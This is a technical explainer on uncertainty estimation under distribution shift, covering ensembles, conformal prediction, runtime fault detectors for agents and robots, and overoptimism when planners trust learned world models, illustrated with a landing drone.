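The most direct way is to train an ensemble of networks. They usually share one architecture and one dataset but start from different random weights and are trained on the examples in a different order. For each new input, the average of their outputs is the prediction, and their disagreement is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one network predicts that a drone will land 20 cm from the centre of the pad and another predicts 40 cm, each with a variance of 25 cm² to allow for gusts. The combined variance is the average variance, 25 cm², plus the variance between the two predictions, 100 cm². That gives a standard deviation of about 11 cm, more than double the 5 cm from either network alone.

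Dropout produces a similar spread from a single network. During training, it switches off a random set of units at each step so that the network's output doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on and run the same input many times, each run acts like a slightly different network.

A Bayesian neural network assigns a probability to every possible setting θ of its weights, given the training data D, and averages the predictions of all of them:

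p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so engineers replace p(θ | D) with something simpler, usually a bell curve. Variational inference learns a mean and a width for every weight during training, then samples whole networks from them. The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and measures how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their final values. Where the loss barely rises, many settings of the weights fit the data, so the curve is wide. Engineers often apply the Laplace approximation only to the last layer to save computation.

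Distance-aware networks avoid sampling by estimating how far an input is from the training data. This requires features that keep different inputs apart, so these networks limit how much each layer can amplify or shrink differences. The last layer of SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process) is an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) measures how dense the training data are near the input in feature space, much as the Mahalanobis score does.

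| Method | Training | Runs per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | Five networks | Five |
| Dropout | One network | Often dozens |
| Variational Bayesian network | One network, with two numbers per weight | Often dozens |
| Last-layer Laplace | One ordinary network, then a fit to its last layer | One, with only the last layer resampled |
| SNGP or DDU | One network with constrained layers | One |

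In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used such estimates as OOD scores when comparing 23 methods. The table gives AUROC for near novelty, then far novelty.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 / 0.779 | 0.872 / 0.912 |
| Ensemble | 0.783 / 0.820 | 0.901 / 0.928 |
| Dropout | 0.773 / 0.780 | 0.838 / 0.894 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.748 / 0.778 | 0.828 / 0.835 |
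| Laplace | 0.785 / 0.821 | 0.868 / 0.901 |
| SNGP | 0.752 / 0.767 | 0.847 / 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.681 / 0.798 | 0.899 / 0.935 |

On ImageNet, the ensemble improved detection of far out-of-distribution inputs by four points but improved detection of near ones by less than one point. Laplace matched the ensemble with a fraction of the compute, though it gave no benefit on CIFAR-10. Dropout was no better than a single network on ImageNet and worse on CIFAR-10. DDU did well on CIFAR-10 but was the worst of these methods at detecting near out-of-distribution inputs on ImageNet.

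### Splitting the total

Write p_m for the prediction of model m, p̄ for the average of all M predictions, and H for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y)

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I(y; m)

These are the total, aleatoric and epistemic terms introduced earlier, in that order. The epistemic term, called mutual information, measures how much an observer would learn from the answer about which model is right.

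Suppose one network gives a 90% chance that a pad is clear and a 10% chance that it is blocked, while another gives the reverse. Their average is 50/50, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network alone has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are the epistemic part.

| Chance of a clear pad, by model | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
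| 90% and 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 95% and 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Entropy is not the only option. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the variance of each label instead:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_m(1 − p_m) + variance of p_m

For the networks at 90% and 10%, this gives 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16, so the epistemic share is 64%, compared with 53% under the entropy split. An engineer can therefore use either measure to compare inputs, but should not read much into the exact share.

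### Why the members of an ensemble can be wrong together

In the last row of the table, both models are confident and the epistemic term is zero. It would still be zero if the pad were blocked. Disagreement reveals only the errors that the models do not share, and the models have a lot in common.

If every obstacle in the simulator casts a shadow, looking for shadows is an easy way to find blocked pads, and every member of the ensemble may learn it because they all train on the same flights. On an overcast day in the city, all five could then report that a pad is clear when there is a crate on it. Training fifty members would not help, because the extra forty-five would train on the same flights.

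A shared architecture and training method can also make ensemble members extend the same pattern beyond their data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) points out that networks built from the common ReLU units continue in straight lines outside the training range. These lines may diverge or stay close together, and the ensemble signals high uncertainty only when they diverge.

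Training an ensemble or Bayesian neural network on more data from familiar categories can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer to images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the range of plausible weights narrowed, and detection of other categories fell towards that of a single network. This happened because the epistemic term measures only uncertainty about the boundaries between the three training categories, which the extra images had reduced.

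### Can the two parts be separated in practice?

If the split worked as intended, a blurry photograph of a familiar pad would raise mainly the aleatoric part, and a new kind of roof would raise mainly the epistemic part. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* with twelve methods that produce both numbers. On ImageNet, the two parts ranked images in nearly the same order, with rank correlations from 0.78 to 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but Mucsányi et al. estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

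One reason is that a network also has to learn the aleatoric part, the noise in the data. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, stress that a system that lacks knowledge of a region also doesn't know how noisy it is. Training does not constrain the noise estimate far from the data. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), on facial expression recognition, likewise notes that both parts rise when images are corrupted, and concludes that developers must check a split against outside evidence.

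The formula can also be far off. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that the estimate can be poor when data are scarce. Suppose that before any trial of the drone's landing gear on ice, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, which the formula splits into 0.72 bits aleatoric and 0.28 bits epistemic. If the gear in fact always grips, enough landings would remove the entire bit.

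By contrast, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a successful split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Its epistemic estimate, the variance of an ensemble, tracked the model's errors. Its aleatoric estimate, which the model learned separately, tracked disagreement among human annotators, but only on datasets that recorded such disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues also found a promising pair of separate tools, the Mahalanobis score and the ordinary uncertainty of a single network, which had a rank correlation of just 0.15.

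These results are compatible because two estimators can measure different things if each has its own source of information, while two numbers that a formula derives from one set of predictions usually measure much the same thing. The practical benefit of the epistemic part is also unclear. When Hofman and colleagues used uncertainty to choose which examples to label next, total uncertainty generally worked at least as well as the epistemic part alone.

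### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence without estimating what the network lacks. It divides every logit by one positive number T before applying the softmax function:

p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)/T) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T)

Engineers choose the temperature T that makes the predicted probabilities best fit a held-out set of labelled examples. The logits (2, 0) give a confidence of 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. The method takes almost no computation, and it cannot change which category ranks first, so accuracy stays the same.

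With two categories, temperature scaling does not change how inputs rank by confidence, so it cannot help a drone tell good landings from bad ones. With the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that it greatly reduced calibration error but separated right answers from wrong ones no better than an unscaled network did.

A single temperature for all inputs can be wrong after a distribution shift. Suppose T = 2 is right for the simulator, but in the city only 62% of the calls with logits (2, 0) are correct. The drone would need T = 4 there, and it couldn't learn that from simulator data, however much it had.

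### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers and specifies how often the set should contain the correct one. It works with any trained model. Here is an example with a target of 80%, nine labelled calibration images not used in training, and three possible labels: clear pad, blocked pad and no pad.

1. Score each calibration image as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to its correct label. Suppose the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85.
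2. Find the position of the threshold by multiplying the target by one more than the number of images, rounding up if necessary. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60.
3. For a new image, keep every label whose score would be at most 0.60, meaning every label with a probability of at least 40%.

If the network gives 93% to "clear", 5% to "blocked" and 2% to "no pad", the set is {clear}. If it gives 48%, 44% and 8%, the set is {clear, blocked}, and a drone programmed to be cautious could request help from a person.

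If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being in the first eight, or slightly more if there are ties. This guarantee holds even if the network is badly calibrated or inaccurate, but the sets are then larger.

The argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the ten images is equally probable. If city images produce higher scores than simulated ones, they will land in the ninth and tenth places too often, and the sets will miss more than 20% of the time.

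Exchangeability can fail even when the environment stays the same. Lawal and colleagues predicted the remaining life of jet engines using intervals with a target coverage of 95%. When they calibrated on whole engines that the model had not trained on, the intervals covered 96% of cases from other new engines. When they calibrated on separate readings from the engines used in training, coverage fell to 90%, and to 78% in the worst band of remaining life. The model's predictions were more accurate for the engines it had trained on, which made the calibration scores too small. For the drone, this suggests calibrating on whole flights or neighbourhoods that are absent from training, instead of on individual frames.

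The guarantee is also only an average. Hofman and colleagues tested conformal sets on microscope images of mouse bone, each with about 15 expert labels. Overall, the sets contained the correct label about 90% of the time, as intended, because the easy images made up for the others. But depending on the variant, only 74% to 79% of images had a set that covered at least 90% of the experts' labels.

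### What weighted and online versions recover

Weighted conformal prediction restores the guarantee when the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to each input does not. It gives each calibration image a weight based on how much more common such images are in the new setting:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The total also includes the new image's own weight, because its score is still unknown. Suppose the images that scored 0.60 and 0.85 show dusk, the other seven show daylight, and the new image shows dusk. If dusk images count double, the total weight is 7 + 4 + 2 = 13, and the threshold must cover 80% of it, or 10.4. Scores up to 0.60 cover only 9, so the threshold rises to 0.85, and the set now includes any label with a probability of at least 15%. If dusk images count five times, the total is 22 and the threshold must cover 17.6. All nine calibration images cover only 17, so the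 method has to return every label, which amounts to abstaining.

Weighting therefore shrinks the effective calibration set. Its size is often measured as (Σw)² / Σw², which in the last case makes the nine images equivalent to about five equally weighted ones. In the milder shifts that Lawal and colleagues tested, weighting raised average coverage from 91% to 95%, and coverage in the worst subgroup from 83% to 92%, on the six datasets where they knew the correct weights. The weighted method abstained on 26% of cases. With exact weights instead of estimates, it abstained on 28%, so better estimates would not have reduced abstentions.

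Reweighting the old data cannot help when none of them resemble the new case. In five tests that required prediction beyond the training range, the method abstained 98% of the time. Abstaining is usually the right response, but the few answers it did give were not always reliable. For old concrete, it answered 3% of cases, and its predicted range contained the true value in only 67% of those.

Online versions need no knowledge of the shift. Adaptive conformal inference, a standard one, changes the permitted error rate α_t after every result:

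α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the permitted rate adjusts. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.04, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.01. The rate cannot move far outside the range from zero to one, because at zero the set includes every label, so it cannot miss and the rate rises, and at one the set is empty, so it must miss and the rate falls. Adding up the updates shows that after 1,000 landings the share of misses is within 1.7 percentage points of 20%, however the images change.

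This guarantee applies only to the average over a long run, not to the next landing. The method also needs the correct answer after each prediction, and it widens its sets only after misses. Even if the network has become useless, the method can meet its target by returning every label four times out of five and missing on the fifth.

### What happens as the shift grows

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared these methods under increasing distribution shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) reports that temperature scaling worked on familiar data but often failed under even moderate shift. Ensembles stayed better calibrated, according to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), and became the standard recommendation.

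Recent tests confirm the earlier finding about temperature scaling, but ensembles performed worse than in earlier tests. Lawal and colleagues trained 12 methods on seven engineering datasets and used each to produce intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. In the mild shift, the test cases were mostly skewed towards one end of the training range. In the severe shift, they lay beyond that range or came from changed conditions, such as a new engine fault. The table shows the percentage of true values inside the intervals.

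| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 96 | 91 | 81 | 60 |
| Dropout | 96 | 93 | 85 | 65 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 96 | 90 | 81 | 54 |
| Gaussian process | 93 | 87 | 79 | 70 |
| Standard conformal | 96 | 89 | 79 | 48 |
| Conformal, scaled by a Gaussian process | 96 | 94 | 90 | 75 |
| Weighted conformal, answered cases only | 96 | 95 | 91 | 88 |

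The methods failed in different ways. Under severe shift, the ensemble's intervals were still generally wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they were not wide enough. The ensemble could therefore still help rank cases by risk, even though its stated 95% coverage was wrong. Standard conformal intervals cannot do this because their width is constant. In a test on buildings with more glass than any in training, the conformal methods built on decision trees kept predicting the heating demand of the most glazed buildings they had seen, and their intervals covered 3% to 4% of the true values. The Gaussian process did better partly because its intervals became so wide that they spanned, on average, more than half of the full range of the predicted quantity.

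Tuning did not fix this. Settings that improved the intervals on held-out training data also tended to improve them under mild shift, but the correlation between held-out performance and performance under severe shift was only 0.04. Some failures were also sudden. An air-quality sensor calibrated before December lost coverage as soon as winter began, so checks in the preceding months would have given no warning.

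Image classifiers show a similar decline in calibration. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that calibration error rose steadily with the severity of corruption for every method it tested. Temperature scaling was often still better than no correction, but it deteriorated badly under heavy noise. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) reported that an ensemble's calibration error passed 16% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, while its own method stayed near 5% to 6%, though the gap narrowed on a smaller network. In *ST-LoRA* (2026), DDU needed the least computation to run and was among the best calibrated methods on familiar farm images, but its calibration collapsed fastest under distribution shift.

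Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pre-trained networks on satellite and aerial images with simulated disturbances such as cloud. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could offset the loss of calibration these disturbances caused. A Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud, but tripled it on clear images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet the networks were so confident that a rule to abstain at low confidence rejected almost none of their predictions.

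Mucsányi and colleagues give the main evidence for optimism. When they corrupted ImageNet photographs until accuracy fell below 25%, the uncertainty estimates from nearly all methods still separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, the estimates became worse at this as accuracy fell. They suggest that the variety of ImageNet's training photographs may explain the difference. If so, how well an uncertainty estimate remains reliable when the inputs change depends at least as much on the training data as on the estimation method.

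## How does an acting agent notice that its world has changed?

A classifier only labels the pictures it receives, while the drone's policy also affects which pictures come next, because every throttle command moves the camera. If the drone reacts to a fault, its later readings mix the effects of the fault with the effects of the reaction. A fault can also be undetectable until the drone acts, as with the old battery.

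### Sensor faults and changed consequences

Sensor faults have many causes. Hodge and colleagues list a blurred camera, a worn mounting that vibrates, and a software module that works in Celsius when the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit.

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses two tests to separate sensor faults from changes in the dynamics. In the first, noise enters the observed state after the simulator has computed it, so the machine is where it should be but the reading is wrong. In the second, noise enters the current state and the action before the simulator computes the next state, so the machine itself ends up in the wrong place.

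The distinction between a false reading and a real change in the agent's state blurs once the policy acts on the reading. A drone that acts on a false height reading, for example, will soon be at the wrong height. Delayed readings are hard to detect for a different reason. A height from several steps ago is still a normal height, and it looks wrong only when compared with the commands given since.

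### Four kinds of detector

**Transition error.** A transition model learns from ordinary runs to predict the next state from the current state and action. A detector then compares the prediction with what happened. PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), a standard version, has each network m in an ensemble draw several guesses k for the next state and keeps the smallest error:

score = min over m and k of ‖s′ − ŝ′(m, k)‖²

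Taking the minimum allows for random variation, since a transition scores as normal if any guess is close. Suppose the drone is at 10 m under full throttle, and the guesses for its next height are 10.4, 10.5 and 10.6 m. With a good battery it reaches 10.5 m, and the score is 0. With the old one it reaches 10.2 m, which is 0.2 m from the closest guess, so the score is 0.2² = 0.04.

Ensemble disagreement measures only how far apart the ensemble's predictions are, without comparing them to the state that followed. In the battery example, the predictions are the same for both batteries, so the score doesn't change. It can rise later if the fault takes the drone into states that the training flights rarely reached.

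**Window-feature detectors** summarise the last several readings by their average, spread, slope and similar statistics. They can catch a sensor whose readings are individually plausible but change too much from one step to the next.

**Cumulative sum.** CUSUM, which dates from 1954, adds up small deviations until they amount to something:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k)

Here e_t measures the error at step t, ν is its average on ordinary runs, and k is a slack that absorbs normal variation. Suppose e_t is the gap in centimetres between the drone's predicted and actual climb, ν is 2, k is 1, and an alarm is raised when g exceeds 5. The battery weakens after step 4.

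| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap e | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| e − ν − k | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum g | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The alarm sounds at step 8, the fourth reading after the fault. An alarm set to ignore any gap of 5 or less would have stayed silent, because no single gap was larger than that. One isolated gap of 7 would add only 4 to the sum, which is not enough to trigger the alarm if the sum starts at zero. However, this method may miss a fault for a very long time if the fault raises the average gap by less than the slack.

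### Nine faults in a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench*, published in July 2026, tests eight detectors on LunarLander, a small simulated landing task. The state has eight numbers (position, speed, tilt, rate of turn and a contact flag for each leg), and the agent can fire one of three engines or none. The same trained policy, which lands reliably, controlled every flight. The detectors learned from 30 faultless flights of up to 500 steps. Each fault began at step 166 in 20 test flights, which left 334 steps to detect it.

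Scores can rise towards the end of a flight even when nothing is wrong, so the benchmark compares each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a faultless flight from the same random seed. A detector based on how quickly nearby trajectories diverge (Lyapunov divergence) had an average AUROC of 0.901 when the comparison was with earlier steps of the same flight, but 0.539 with matched steps, because it had mostly been distinguishing late steps from early ones.

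The table gives the best-ranked detector for each fault and its average delay. A flight without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

| Fault | What happens | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors enter all readings | Window features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensor dropout | Readings fall to zero at random | Window features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Broken correlation | Some readings appear in the wrong order | Window features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
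| Regime switch | Readings jump to a new average and spread | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Stuck actuator | An engine command keeps repeating | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Scaled dynamics | Every movement is larger | Transition error | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Gradual drift | Movements grow over 200 steps | Transition error | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Observation delay | Readings arrive several steps late | Transition error | 0.697 | 322.8 |
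| Action-tied dynamics | Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | Transition error | 0.636 | 334.0 |

The detectors caught sensor faults easily but had difficulty with changes in the effects of actions. The fault tied to the agent's action was the hardest to detect, even though a model that takes the action into account should suit it. The transition-error alarm never went off in time to count as a detection. A density estimate did best on the stuck actuator because the repeated command soon pushed the lander into unusual states. It detected those states but did not identify an engine as the cause.

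For the first four faults and the observation delay, the benchmark altered recordings of finished flights, so the policy never had to steer by the false readings. The AUROC of 0.999 for noise was therefore measured on corrupted logs, and a lander reacting to that noise might produce a different pattern.

Detection also depends on the size of the fault. For scaled dynamics, the table's AUROC of 0.927 for transition error comes from a drastic change, with movements 2.2 times their normal size. At the mildest setting, with movements 1.15 times their normal size, the AUROC was only 0.608.

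Averaged over all nine faults, the eight detectors compare as follows.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition error (PEDM) | 0.874 | 38% | 271.9 |
| Window features | 0.839 | 38% | 49.2 |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 61% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder (reconstruction error) | 0.705 | 67% | 130.3 |
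| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 81% | 145.5 |

CUSUM did no better than guessing overall, and it was not the best method even on gradual drift, the kind of fault it is suited to in theory. Its result depends on which error it accumulates, so this is weak evidence against the method itself.

### Why the best-ranked detector sounded late

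PEDM ranked first by AUROC but took 272 of the 334 available steps to raise its alarm. These results are compatible because AUROC does not depend on the threshold that triggers an alarm.

Suppose that over the same four steps, a faultless flight scores 1, 2, 1, 2 and a faulty one scores 4, 5, 4, 5. Every faulty score is above every faultless one, so the AUROC is 1. But touchdowns are hard to predict, so suppose one faultless landing in the calibration data scored 9. If the threshold is the highest score on faultless data, it is 9, and the faulty flight never triggers the alarm. PEDM's threshold in the benchmark was set by this rule.

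A lower threshold triggers the alarm earlier. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) retested PEDM with the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, and its average delay was 12.5 steps. Much of the difference may come from the faults, because the new comparison covered six tasks but only four faults, all among the easier ones on the list: noise, dropout, regime switch and the stuck actuator.

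The lower threshold also raised false alarms on about 5% of clean steps, or 25 in a faultless flight of 500 steps. If false alarms were independent, a detector with no information would raise its first after about 20 steps on average. Real false alarms cluster, and CUSUM at the same threshold setting took 182.5 steps, so PEDM's short delay does reflect some skill. But a delay is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. In the July benchmark, for example, CUSUM raised the earliest alarm for the action-tied fault, after 146 steps, even though its AUROC was only 0.470.

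*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can get a short detection time by raising an alarm immediately on every run. The paper therefore ranks detectors on speed only if they correctly classify at least 40% of failed runs and at least 40% of successful ones.

An engineer can also control false alarms per run instead of per step, by taking the highest score from each of several successful runs and applying conformal prediction to those scores. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this simple but conservative. Per-run control suits practical use because one false alarm may be enough to stop a delivery.

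### Two statistics against hundreds

PEDM needs an ensemble of neural networks, and DEXTER, a well-known window detector, computes 794 features for each sensor reading's recent history. Aljaafari and colleagues asked how much of this is necessary. Their detector, DEEDEE, computes two statistics for each reading over a window of ten steps. One is the average. The other measures how similar the latest value x_w is to the earlier ones:

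similarity = s · exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σ_i (x_w − x_i)²

The constants s and σ set the similarity's scale and sensitivity. With a window of three, the heights 10, 10, 10 give d = 0, while 8, 12, 10 give d = 8. Both average 10, so only the similarity shows the jitter. A steady 13, 13, 13 also gives d = 0, so only the average distinguishes it from 10, 10, 10. An isolation forest turns each pair of statistics into a score. It is a set of random decision trees that scores a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. DEEDEE then averages the scores over all readings.

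In 24 tests with noise that persisted from step to step, DEEDEE's AUROC averaged 0.82, against 0.75 for DEXTER and 0.60 for PEDM. Half of these tests disturbed the dynamics, so the advantage was not limited to sensor faults. Training DEEDEE took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

The order reversed for some faults in the agent's own actions, with PEDM ahead of DEEDEE. In Reacher, a simulated arm that moves to a target, PEDM detected severe random errors in the executed actions with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.65 for DEEDEE. For a severe constant offset, the scores were 0.98 and 0.72. DEEDEE uses only the observations, so it has no record of what the arm was supposed to do. For mild versions of these faults, however, DEEDEE was ahead, scoring 0.65 to 0.73 against about 0.6 for PEDM.

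These figures compare steps before and after the fault within the same run, without the matched clean flights used in *OOD-RL-Bench*, so some of the apparent detection could be drift. When Mittag and colleagues marked a point partway through clean runs as the start of a fault, 8 of their 15 detectors reported a change there. DEXTER was not one of the eight, which is mildly reassuring for DEEDEE because the two have similar designs, but DEEDEE itself was not included in the test.

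### A negative result on time reversal

A transition can have a large prediction error because something is wrong or because that kind of transition is always hard to predict. Mittag and colleagues hoped to separate the two with an idea from statistical physics. They trained one model to predict the next state and another to work backwards from the next state to the current one, then compared the probabilities that the models gave to what happened:

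contrast = log q_forward(s′ | s, a) − log q_backward(s | s′, a)

If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should largely cancel out. At each step of a run, the detector measures how far the contrast is from its usual value at that step, then averages the result over the last 20 steps.

The detector with both forward and backward models ranked first among 15 detectors across the six simulated tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.958 against 0.917 for PEDM. A control that used only the forward model, with the same calibration and averaging, had an AUROC 0.002 higher, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty, and raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner. The backward model added no measurable benefit, and Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version.

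The gains came from more ordinary choices. At a medium fault size, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040 but delayed the alarm by 4 steps. Calibrating each step of the run separately added 0.009 and made the alarm 16 steps earlier. Including the action added only 0.010. An earlier, looser trial, with one policy and no matched clean runs, had made that last gain look nine times as large, at 0.09.

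Actions may still matter despite the small gain. The policies were nearly deterministic, so the agent's actions could mostly be predicted from the state, and the main comparison did not include the action-tied fault. Where the team could test that fault, the results varied widely. Their detector scored about 0.90 on a simple version of the video game Breakout, but no detector scored above 0.65 on Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm.

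### From small simulations to physical robots

A simulator can run the same flight twice, once with a fault and once without, which is impossible on real hardware. This comparison helps identify which signal responds to which fault and exposes mistakes such as confusing drift with a detector's response to a fault. Simulated tasks are much less useful for estimating how often a real machine would raise false alarms. The faults in these benchmarks occur one at a time and either start abruptly or grow on a fixed schedule, and most of the agents read a short list of numbers instead of camera images.

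*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative physical test. The researchers trained a da Vinci research robot to copy a human operator and built a detector around a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. The world model learned from successful runs to predict the next camera images from recent images and the commands sent to the arm. The researchers set the alarm threshold at the detector's highest score in 19 further successful runs.

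Across two simulated and two physical tasks, the detector caught 95.6% of failures using the robot's wrist camera, with false alarms on 2.5% of successful runs and an average delay of 0.98 seconds. In the physical tasks, pulling back synthetic tissue and inserting a small tube, it caught 76 of 80 failures (95%) and raised no false alarms in 40 runs. A detector with a conservative threshold can therefore still raise the alarm quickly if failures produce scores well above that threshold.

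Without the commands, overall detection fell to 83.4%. The clearest case was a frozen camera during tube insertion. A repeated image is an ordinary image, and the version without commands caught 2 of 10 freezes. With the commands, which implied that the picture should have changed, the detector caught 9. (A dedicated check for repeated frames might do this job more cheaply, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.)

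Camera position mattered even more. With a fixed camera, the same method caught only 46.2% of failures. The researchers caused most of the failures themselves. The wrist-camera detector caught 98.7% of those, but 87.8% of the ones that arose naturally. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, though it still comes from one operator's demonstrations and artificial tissue.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. A technician steered the robot remotely, so the study tested the detector rather than a learned policy. A detector using the world model's stated uncertainty classified 92.0% of runs correctly, compared with 87.9% for one using its prediction error. With only 16 test runs, that gap is too small to settle which signal is better. In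 the surgical study, 4.1% of failures were detected using uncertainty and 19.7% using prediction error. Far more were detected using a score of how well the observed outcome fitted the model's predictions.

The uncertainty score rose before the robot dropped a cable, but it also rose during harmless, abandoned attempts to grab one, which were rare in training. Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a change of operator would weaken the statistical guarantee behind their threshold. This is a limitation for an alarm meant to catch worn hardware, because slow wear can also raise the scores of successful runs.

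How quickly an agent must notice a change depends on the machine. *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments* (Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni, 2026) aims to identify a damaged leg from a four-legged robot's internal sensors so that its controller can switch to a three-legged gait. The robot may have little time to do this. In hardware tests for *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a walking policy that could not adapt typically lost stability and fell shortly after the researchers restricted one leg's joints or loaded 5 kg onto the robot's body.

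## What happens when a planner trusts a learned model of the world?

A planner can use the same world model that helps detect faults to choose a machine's next move. The drone could simulate thousands of ways down to a pad and fly the one with the best predicted outcome. Model errors do more damage in planning than in fault detection, because a fault detector uses the model only where the drone actually flies, while a planner compares predictions for every plan it considers and picks the plan with the highest predicted score.

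### How the search works

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *WOMBET*, define the best plan as the sequence of H actions that maximises

E [ Σ_k γᵏ r(s_k, a_k) ], summed over steps k = 0 to H − 1

The world model predicts the states s_k, r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A typical planner proposes many action sequences, runs each through the model, adds up the predicted rewards, and then tries variations on the best ones. The machine carries out only the first action of the best plan, observes the resulting state, and plans again. Replanning corrects for drift, but it can't repair a propeller broken by the first action, and the next plan may rely on the same model error.

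Engineers can also do the planning in advance by training a policy inside the model. Much of the research on this uses only a fixed set of recordings, a setting known as offline reinforcement learning. The model's errors then remain because there are no new trials to correct them.

### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Suppose 100 plans are all truly worth 0, and the model's ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The ratings are right on average, but the best-looking plan has an average rating of about 2.5. Searching harder makes the overrating worse:

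| Plans compared | Average rating of the best-looking plan | True worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0 |

Search still helps when the plans differ in true value. If the true values and the rating errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-rated of 100 plans has a rating of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8, so the planner has found a good plan, but half of the plan's apparent advantage is error.

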